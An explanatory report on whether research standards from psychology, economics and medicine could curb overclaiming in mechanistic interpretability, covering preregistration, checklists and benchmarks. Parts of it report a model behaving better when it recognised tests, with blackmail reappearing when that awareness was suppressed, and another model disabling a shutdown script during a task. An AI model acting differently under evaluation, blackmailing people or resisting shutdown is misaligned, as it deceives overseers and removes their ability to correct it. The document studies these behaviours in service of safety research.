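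*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 standard papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

The 96% is implausible on its own. A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. With the usual 5% threshold for significance,

share of positive results = (share of true hypotheses × power) + (share of false hypotheses × 0.05)

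Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with 80% power would produce positive results only 80% of the time. To reach 96% without selective reporting, psychologists would need almost all their hypotheses to be true and their studies to have at least about 96% power. Selective reporting must therefore have inflated the figure, unless psychology studies are far more powerful than most researchers believe.

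The new format may not have caused the whole gap of 52 percentage points. Authors might choose Registered Reports for risky ideas, or to repeat a result they distrust. When Scheel and colleagues excluded direct replications, the share of positive results in Registered Reports rose only to 50%, so replications explain little of the gap. But the team found its standard papers by searching for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis", so the two groups could differ in other ways.

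O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each Registered Report with two standard papers from the same journal and period. On average, the results at least partly supported 46% of the hypotheses in Registered Reports and 78% of those in standard papers. This gap is large, but smaller than the one Scheel and colleagues found. O'Mahony counted every hypothesis instead of just the first. Matching by journal doesn't control for authors' reasons for choosing the format.

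Parapsychology can serve much like a null baseline in interpretability, because most scientists think it has no real effects to find. If they are right, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance. *Registered reports* analyses an early use of the format in this field. Of 131 tests in Registered Reports, 8.4% were significant (95% confidence interval 4.0% to 16.8%), compared with 28.4% of 232 tests in other papers. Only the Registered Reports rate is compatible with chance, and the rate in other papers is far above it.

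There is also evidence that Registered Reports are better studies. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a comparison in which 353 researchers rated 29 Registered Reports and 57 standard papers. They judged the Registered Reports much more rigorous and about equally novel. These ratings are opinions, though, and nobody randomly assigned authors to a format.

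### Is a public plan enough?

Ordinary preregistration, in which researchers post a plan but journals decide whether to publish after seeing the results, has a weaker record. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 others on related topics from the same years. It excluded Registered Reports, which earlier comparisons had mixed in with ordinary preregistration. The preregistered studies had larger samples and more often included a calculation of the sample size they needed, but they did not have fewer positive results or smaller effects.

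Preregistration was therefore associated with better study design but not with less selective reporting. However, van den Akker and colleagues counted results differently in the two groups, which may have hidden a difference. For preregistered studies, they counted the first result that matched each hypothesis in the plan, while for the others they counted nearly every result that was not a routine check or an exploratory test. If main results are more often positive than minor ones, including the minor ones would lower the share of positive results in the papers that were not preregistered.

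### What can interpretability learn from economics?

Lin and Liu want interpretability authors to name the strategy that identifies a mechanism and list its assumptions, as economists do for causal claims. Economists have followed this practice for decades, but it has not stopped them from reporting results selectively.

In *Methods Matter*, Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2020) analysed more than 21,000 hypothesis tests from 25 leading economics journals for signs of publication bias and p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until a result becomes significant. A result is significant at the 5% level if the absolute value of its test statistic, z, is above 1.96. Without p-hacking or publication bias, about as many results should fall just below this threshold as just above it. A cluster just above it suggests that authors or journals have been selecting results.

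Selective reporting was worst in papers that used instrumental variables, followed by papers that used difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time between two groups. It was less of a problem in randomised trials and in regression discontinuity designs, which compare cases just above and below a cut-off. An instrumental variable affects the outcome only by changing the suspected cause. For example, a draft lottery can help to show how military service affects earnings, provided that the lottery affects earnings only through service. Economists routinely state and defend this assumption, and instrumental variables are the method best known for having an explicit assumption, but papers that used them still showed the most selective reporting.

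Brodeur and colleagues found no evidence that the problem was decreasing over time, that revising papers for reviewers reduced it, or that the five most prestigious journals had less of it. In a 2022 reply, they report that other researchers replicated the results after correcting for rounding errors.

Lin and Liu's proposal could still work despite this evidence, because selective reporting and unstated assumptions are different faults, and a rule may fix one without affecting the other. Economists might also make more causal claims that their methods cannot support if they did not state their assumptions. But nobody has measured that benefit in economics, so the field provides a model for writing such disclosures but no evidence that they reduce overclaiming.

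Detailed advance plans have a better record in economics. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, studied 15,992 tests from 314 papers on randomised trials. Researchers had preregistered 83 of the trials, but only 44 of those included a pre-analysis plan, which states the hypotheses and how the researchers will test them. Preregistration alone made no detectable difference to p-hacking or publication bias, but trials with a plan showed less of both, at least around the 5% significance threshold.

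Researchers had chosen whether to write a plan, so some of the difference may arise because more careful researchers chose to write one. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the association might disappear if journals made plans compulsory, since authors could then submit vague ones. The main economics registry doesn't vet plans or set minimum standards. Preregistration in psychology normally includes an analysis plan, yet van den Akker and colleagues found no fall in positive results, which is another reason for caution. The two studies measured selective reporting in different ways, which may explain part of the disagreement.

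### Machine learning's own checklists

Many interpretability papers already come with a checklist. In 2019, NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, required authors to complete one at submission and again for the final version. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that reviewers found the answers useful for evaluating the paper in only 34% of their responses.

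Natural language processing conferences introduced a similar form. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) explains that authors had to indicate whether their paper contained each piece of information, but did not have to include it. An author could therefore comply fully by answering "no" to every question. Reviewers could see the answers, but the organisers did not publish them with the papers.

The current NeurIPS checklist is stricter. Organisers reject a paper without review if the checklist is missing, and they publish the answers with the paper, according to the instructions reproduced in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). Authors answer each question "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and justify the answer in a sentence or two. Reviewers consider the answers when they evaluate the paper.

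The first question in the 2024 version, which *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reproduces, is about overclaiming. Authors must state whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction "accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope". Interpretability authors who submit to NeurIPS have therefore vouched for the scope of their claims for years. Joshi and colleagues' audit found gaps between claims and evidence in papers from the same period, but it did not compare papers whose authors had answered the question with those whose authors had not. No randomised trial seems to have tested whether the question changes what authors write.

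Asking authors whether their claims are justified might not reduce overclaiming, because authors who overclaim usually believe their claims and can honestly answer "yes". A more specific question, such as which models and prompts they tested, would let a reviewer compare the answer with the paper's title.

### Enforcement, timing and specificity

Reforms seem to have worked better when somebody checked compliance. The compulsory checklist at *Nature* journals was more effective than the *PLOS ONE* checklist, which changed little and which nobody checked. Hair and colleagues also cite evidence that reporting improves when peer reviewers assess compliance. But checking works only if the checkers can recognise the fault, and peer reviewers often miss spin.

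Timing may matter more for the results themselves. The share of positive results differs most between Registered Reports and standard papers, and Registered Reports are the only one of these reforms in which the journal commits to publishing a study before the results are known. But they also include a detailed plan and expert review of the methods, so it is unclear how much the timing contributes. The economics study provides the most direct evidence that specificity matters, because preregistration was associated with less p-hacking only when it included a plan.

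The interpretability proposals differ on all three features.

| Proposal | Who checks | What authors commit to before the results | How specific it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Liu's disclosure protocol | Peer reviewers | Nothing | Lists assumptions for each method |
| Joshi and colleagues' claims checklist | The authors themselves | Nothing | Compares the wording of a claim with its evidence |
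| Lan and colleagues' audit | An auditor with the code | Nothing | Names the prompts, metrics and seeds to check |
| Mechanistic Validity's tiers | Whoever grades the claim | A prediction, for the top tier only | Gives numerical thresholds for some criteria |
| Bugaud's framework | Anyone who compares the result with the registered prediction | A prediction, before generating the test data | Tests the prediction on models not yet examined |

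The audit has the strongest enforcement, because the auditor can rerun the experiments. Joshi and colleagues' checklist addresses conclusions most directly, but authors apply it to themselves after they have their results, much as they did with the ARRIVE checklist. Chen and colleagues' neuroimaging platform comes closest to enforcing a limit on conclusions, because it restricts how strongly an AI agent may word a result. None of the proposals in the table would have a journal accept a paper before the results are known.

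Advance commitments are also harder to verify in interpretability than in medicine. A trial takes years, so a registration date can show that researchers named their outcome before they could have seen it. An ablation on a small public model may take minutes, and an author could run it first and then register the result as a prediction. Bugaud's requirement to test unexamined models doesn't solve this if the author chooses the models and only says that nobody has looked at them. A reviewer could choose the model or the prompts after the author has registered the prediction, which would make it much harder for the author to see the result first.

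Authors can also register predictions that are almost certain to succeed. He et al. certified nearly 99% of the narrow claims they had registered in advance. Their tests were demanding, so the rate isn't evidence of bias. But it shows that success rates can stay high even with preregistration, and that reviewers would need to judge how likely a prediction was to fail before giving credit for it.

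## Is it too early for standards, and would practical tests do better?

Medicine had been running randomised trials for almost fifty years when the CONSORT reporting guidelines appeared in 1996. Most techniques in mechanistic interpretability are less than ten years old, and researchers still disagree about what some of them show. Some people therefore think standards should wait. Others would rather judge interpretability by whether it is useful, or by how well its methods do on networks whose workings are already known.

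### Too young for rules?

Lan and colleagues respond to two arguments for waiting to set standards. The first is that the field is so young that formal rules would restrict its methods and discourage exploration. The second is that new techniques replace old ones so quickly that a standard for any of them would soon be useless.

They partly accept the first version of the objection. They think a new field benefits from starting out free-form, and they admit that researchers don't yet agree on good experimental practice. But they propose starting with minimal guidelines that anyone can challenge, because even a bad first draft shows where people disagree. If researchers wait, the literature may become too large and varied to organise. They reply to the second version that general approaches such as activation patching and circuit discovery are likely to last, much as good programming habits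 have outlasted most software tools.

The recent history of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) makes the case for waiting stronger than this reply suggests. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, according to its essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team compared SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations with a given number of active features. It found designs that did better on this measure, but could not say what a lower error meant for understanding the model. It now thinks it would have progressed much faster with a different measure. A standard written in early 2024 would probably have required reconstruction accuracy and pushed other groups in the same direction.

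A rule requiring authors to state the size of their SAE and report whether its features reappear at another size would have stayed useful much longer. The argument for waiting is therefore strong for rules that fix a score or threshold, such as Mechanistic Validity's 70% recovery, but weak for rules that require authors to report what they did and what they have not ruled out.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes, but does not endorse, a "wait and see" position that gathering evidence in a messy way takes less effort at this early stage than stopping to work out deeper theories. Jack Lindsey, who leads an interpretability team at Anthropic, is wary of objective tests during research, though he finds them useful as a final check. According to Google DeepMind, one project he supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and continued for a month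 or two without a clear goal. A test chosen at the start might have led nowhere, but the researchers eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to the model's usual persona. This gave them a testable question, whether strengthening that direction would make the model harder to jailbreak.

This is a good reason not to regulate how researchers explore, but it is a weak argument against rules for what they claim afterwards, which is what nearly all the proposals cover.

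### Judging work by its usefulness

Google DeepMind's team has largely given up on complete reverse-engineering and calls its new approach pragmatic interpretability. A researcher picks a "North Star", a real goal such as stopping AI models from behaving differently when tested, and then a proxy task that measures progress towards it on today's models. The researcher tries the simplest methods first, such as rewording the prompt, and moves to more complicated ones only if those fail.

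The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. They understood very little of the mechanism, so a claim about it would have earned a low grade on any of the scales proposed for interpretability, but the result mattered for judging whether the model was safe.

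Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, had called for tests of this kind in a series of blog posts, which he discussed in an interview with Filan (2023). He wanted interpretability tools to help engineers predict how a network will handle unfamiliar inputs, control it by editing it, or replace it with something simpler. To show what such a test could look like, he and his colleagues hid 12 "Trojans" in an image classifier, each a trigger that made the network give a wrong answer. They measured how often nine tools helped people pick out the right trigger in a multiple-choice test. Even with the better tools, people chose correctly less than half the time on average.

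Practical tests can expose a weakness that internal scores miss. A classifier built from a few SAE features mostly did not perform better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, though Google DeepMind's team had expected it to. Reconstruction scores had not revealed this.

Practical tests, such as whether a tool finds hidden Trojans, also avoid the question of what percentage of a model's performance an explanation must account for. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue between researchers, one participant pointed out that GPT-2 small already gets most of the way to GPT-4's performance on a common measure, which counts improvement over a model with some of its parts averaged out. An explanation could therefore account for 90% of GPT-4's performance without covering anything that makes GPT-4 more capable than GPT-2. This participant wanted about 99% for large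 models. Another doubted that anyone could reach 99% and thought that explaining an important part could be enough.

### When does a proxy support a wider claim?

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They cite the same SAE classifiers as an example. In their view, the training data did not determine which features would carry over to new data, so the failure should not have been surprising.

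Their theory implies that such a classifier might fail, but it took a practical test to show that it did. Their argument is more convincing when a test succeeds. For example, the 8% rate in Sonnet 4.5 could mean that the model no longer recognised the tests, or that the intervention caused the bad behaviour by disturbing something else. Google DeepMind's team acknowledges that distinguishing between these explanations is a core difficulty.

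The choice of proxy mattered too. According to Google DeepMind's account, several of the directions that Lindsey's team tried completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but did not lead it to blackmail anyone, while another direction did. A researcher who used the absence of such remarks as the proxy could have chosen a direction that produced no blackmail, and might then have concluded that the model was safe.

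A second case in the same essay has a similar gap. While solving a set of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The team read the model's written reasoning, suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it, and added a sentence saying that shutdown took absolute precedence. The model then always complied. This fits the team's explanation, but a model with a real tendency to resist shutdown would have behaved the same way if a firmer order could override that tendency. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a test with instructions that are clear but less forceful.

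The two sides agree more than this dispute suggests. Google DeepMind's team warns against optimising too hard for a proxy, and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". The team also accepts a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task when the goal is understanding. Lan and colleagues add that "it works" still needs a definition, since a method that steers a model well on one benchmark may do badly in actual use.

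Whether a practical test provides enough evidence depends on the claim. It can support "subtracting this direction makes the model misbehave more often in these tests", but it is not enough to support "this direction is how the model recognises tests" or a prediction that the method will work on next year's models. Joshi and colleagues accept that weaker evidence may be enough for exploration, but argue that anyone deploying a system where mistakes are dangerous needs to know when a method will stop working.

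### A benchmark for methods

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), is a common test for interpretability methods. Its two tracks use four tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Four of its five models are ordinary language models with up to eight billion parameters, and the fifth was trained to contain a known circuit.

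In the circuit track, a method ranks a model's connections by importance. The benchmark then tests circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, so authors can't pick the size that flatters their method. At each size k, the faithfulness f(k) is 0 if the circuit does no better than an empty one and 1 if it matches the model. One score rewards circuits that perform well, and the other rewards circuits that stay close to the model:

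performance score = area under f(k)

distance from the model = area between f(k) and 1

The second score falls to zero for a perfect match and also penalises a circuit that outperforms the model.

The other track tests whether a method has found where a model keeps a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in addition. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry and 30 + 47 does not. If the method has found the carry, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the first answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such swaps that change the output as predicted.

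The benchmark's best-known result comes from this track. On the two multiple-choice tasks, Mueller and colleagues looked for the right answer's position in the list of options.

| Features used | Colours, Gemma-2 | Colours, Llama-3.1 | Science, Gemma-2 | Science, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for the purpose (DAS) | 79% | 78% | 76% | 74% |
| Ordinary dimensions of the activations | 56% | 57% | 63% | 69% |
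| SAE features | 48% | 56% | 54% | 55% |
| All the activity at once | 43% | 49% | 43% | 47% |

*Percentage of swaps with the predicted result, averaged over layers*

SAE features did no better than the model's ordinary dimensions, even though SAEs are meant to find more meaningful units. Mueller and colleagues tested publicly available SAEs and chose features with one method, so a better SAE or a better way of choosing features could still change the result. Every method did poorly on the carried 1, and results for Gemma-2 were no better than chance.

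Distributed alignment search (DAS), which won this track, adjusts its directions to raise the same score that the benchmark uses, although the final test is on new examples. Its win shows that DAS is good at finding ways to control a variable but, given the patching illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, not that it has found the representation the model itself uses.

### Networks with known answers

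Only one of MIB's five models has a known circuit, so it is the only one on which researchers can check a method's answer directly. That model was trained using the approach in *InterpBench* (2024). Researchers write a small program, assign each of its steps to a component of a transformer, and train the transformer so that swapping a component's activity between two inputs has the same effect as swapping the matching variable in the program. They also train the components outside the circuit not to affect the output.

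Results on the known circuit raise a doubt about rankings based on faithfulness. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the method that patches every connection in turn came closest to matching the model, with a distance of 0.02 compared with 0.75 for random circuits. In the network with the known circuit, the benchmark measures how often a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it, so guessing should score about 0.5. The same method scored 0.28, below the random control's 0.44. These are different networks, and Mueller and colleagues note that they ran this slow method on fewer examples, but its success on GPT-2 small does not guarantee that it finds true circuits.

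Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the faithfulness score itself in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* They compared pairs of circuits of equal size to see whether the circuit with the better score also gave the model's answer more often on new prompts. For circuits that four automatic search methods had found in ordinary language models, the better-scoring circuit gave the model's answer less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

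The type of ablation could make this much worse. In one InterpBench model, the researchers compared the known circuit with altered versions of it. When they replaced the excluded signals with signals from another prompt, the worse circuit scored higher in 1.1% of comparisons. When they set those signals to zero, the worse circuit scored higher in 71.7%, and it matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the altered signals that reach the circuit during the test. Restoring some of the model's normal signals reversed 96 of 100 errors they had selected for the experiment, which supports this explanation.

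Their yardstick is imperfect, because they also had to replace signals outside the circuit to see which answers each circuit gives. Many of the errors under the usual replacement method were small. But a leaderboard that ranks methods by faithfulness can evidently reward the wrong circuit, and the error would have been much harder to notice without known circuits.

Planted circuits are an imperfect guide to natural ones. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), which uses planted circuits to test AI agents that explain circuits, acknowledges that they are smaller, more structured and more algorithmic than many mechanisms in naturally trained language models. Components outside a planted circuit also do not affect the output, so the network has no backup heads there to hide the damage from an ablation, which is a common source of error.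 A method that works on a planted circuit may therefore still fail on GPT-2 small, though failure on a planted circuit is a reason to doubt the method.

Researchers can't easily avoid this problem by making the training more natural, because they would then not know which mechanism the network had learned. Google DeepMind's team is wary of artificial settings for a similar reason, and it counts GPT-2 small among them. It wants stronger justification for projects on toy models, tiny language models and models with deliberately planted behaviour, because their quirks may not carry over to advanced models. But it recommends a game in which one group trains a hidden goal into a model and another tries to discover it. This gives researchers a known answer in a more realistic model, although the goal is still planted.

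Benchmark results could help a grader assess an author's claim, but they can't replace the grade. If a method often picks the wrong connections in networks with known circuits, a grader has reason to trust its results less in other networks.

### Who could require anything?

By late 2026, mechanistic interpretability still had no common, enforceable standard. In July, Lan and colleagues wrote in a paper at ACL, a large conference on language processing, that no approach was yet widely accepted and consistently enforced. In November, Barez and colleagues described the field's standards as "still evolving". Individual workshops or laboratories may have their own rules, but authors elsewhere would not have to follow them.

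Conferences have the most direct power because they can reject papers. ACL's website provides a checklist file with Lan and colleagues' own paper, and NeurIPS rejects papers that lack its checklist. These checklists cover their whole fields, so they are a poor place to ask about backup heads or SAE sizes. A conference could add a few questions for interpretability papers only, such as which ablation the authors used and whether another one gave the same result. That would fit Lan and colleagues' call for minimal rules, and organisers could drop questions that stopped being useful.

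Lan and colleagues would rather have guidelines develop through continuous review. On their proposed platform, a user could suggest a rule such as "run test X", citing a study in which the test exposed a false circuit. Others could post experiments for or against the rule, and professional auditors could consult the debate when deciding what to require. The platform would also collect results too small for a paper. As an example, they mention a forum comment that someone reading only the IOI paper would miss. In it, a researcher re-examined the IOI circuit with a stricter test and recovered only a fraction of the original effect.

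Participation is the weak point, because checking other people's work earns researchers little credit. Lan and colleagues therefore suggest public profiles that record each person's reviews, replications and negative results. They admit that a profile would help someone's career only if employers accepted it. When they wrote the paper, they had no users yet and planned to test the idea with surveys and workshops. MIB's leaderboards already exist and need less cooperation, because authors who want to show that their method is better have a reason to submit it. A private test set also makes the ranking harder to game. But submission is voluntary, and the leaderboards don't check what authors write about their results.

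Conference rules do not apply to work that AI companies publish on their own websites. Barez and colleagues' survey colours its citations by publication status, using green for work that has not been peer reviewed. The colours show how a result was published but not how strong the evidence for it is. Outsiders can't repeat an experiment on a model whose weights are private, so only the company, or an auditor it gives access to, can check a result like the 8% for Sonnet 4.5.

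Google DeepMind's essay comes close to a laboratory's code of practice. It advises researchers to compare a new method with simple ones, look for ways a proxy could mislead them, and confirm a finding with evidence that is not stated purely in interpretability terms. For example, "steering with this vector increases blackmail" is better evidence than "this SAE feature seems to represent test awareness". The essay presents this as advice for choosing and checking projects, not as conditions for publishing a claim.

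Regulators could bind companies, but existing rules specify what an explanation must achieve and leave the method open. Lan and colleagues cite Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires enough transparency for organisations using a high-risk system to interpret its output, though the required level is unclear, according to the accompanying guidance. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was more specific in 2023, when it told lenders that refuse credit because of someone's spending to identify the behaviour that led to the refusal rather than give a generic reason. A lender could try to do this with an account of the model's internal mechanism, but the rule doesn't specify how good the evidence for that account must be.

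Before a regulator could adopt an interpretability standard, somebody would have to decide who writes it, how to enforce it without blocking new methods, and how to check claims about the largest models, for which exhaustive testing is too expensive. Lan and colleagues list all three problems but do not claim to have solved them.
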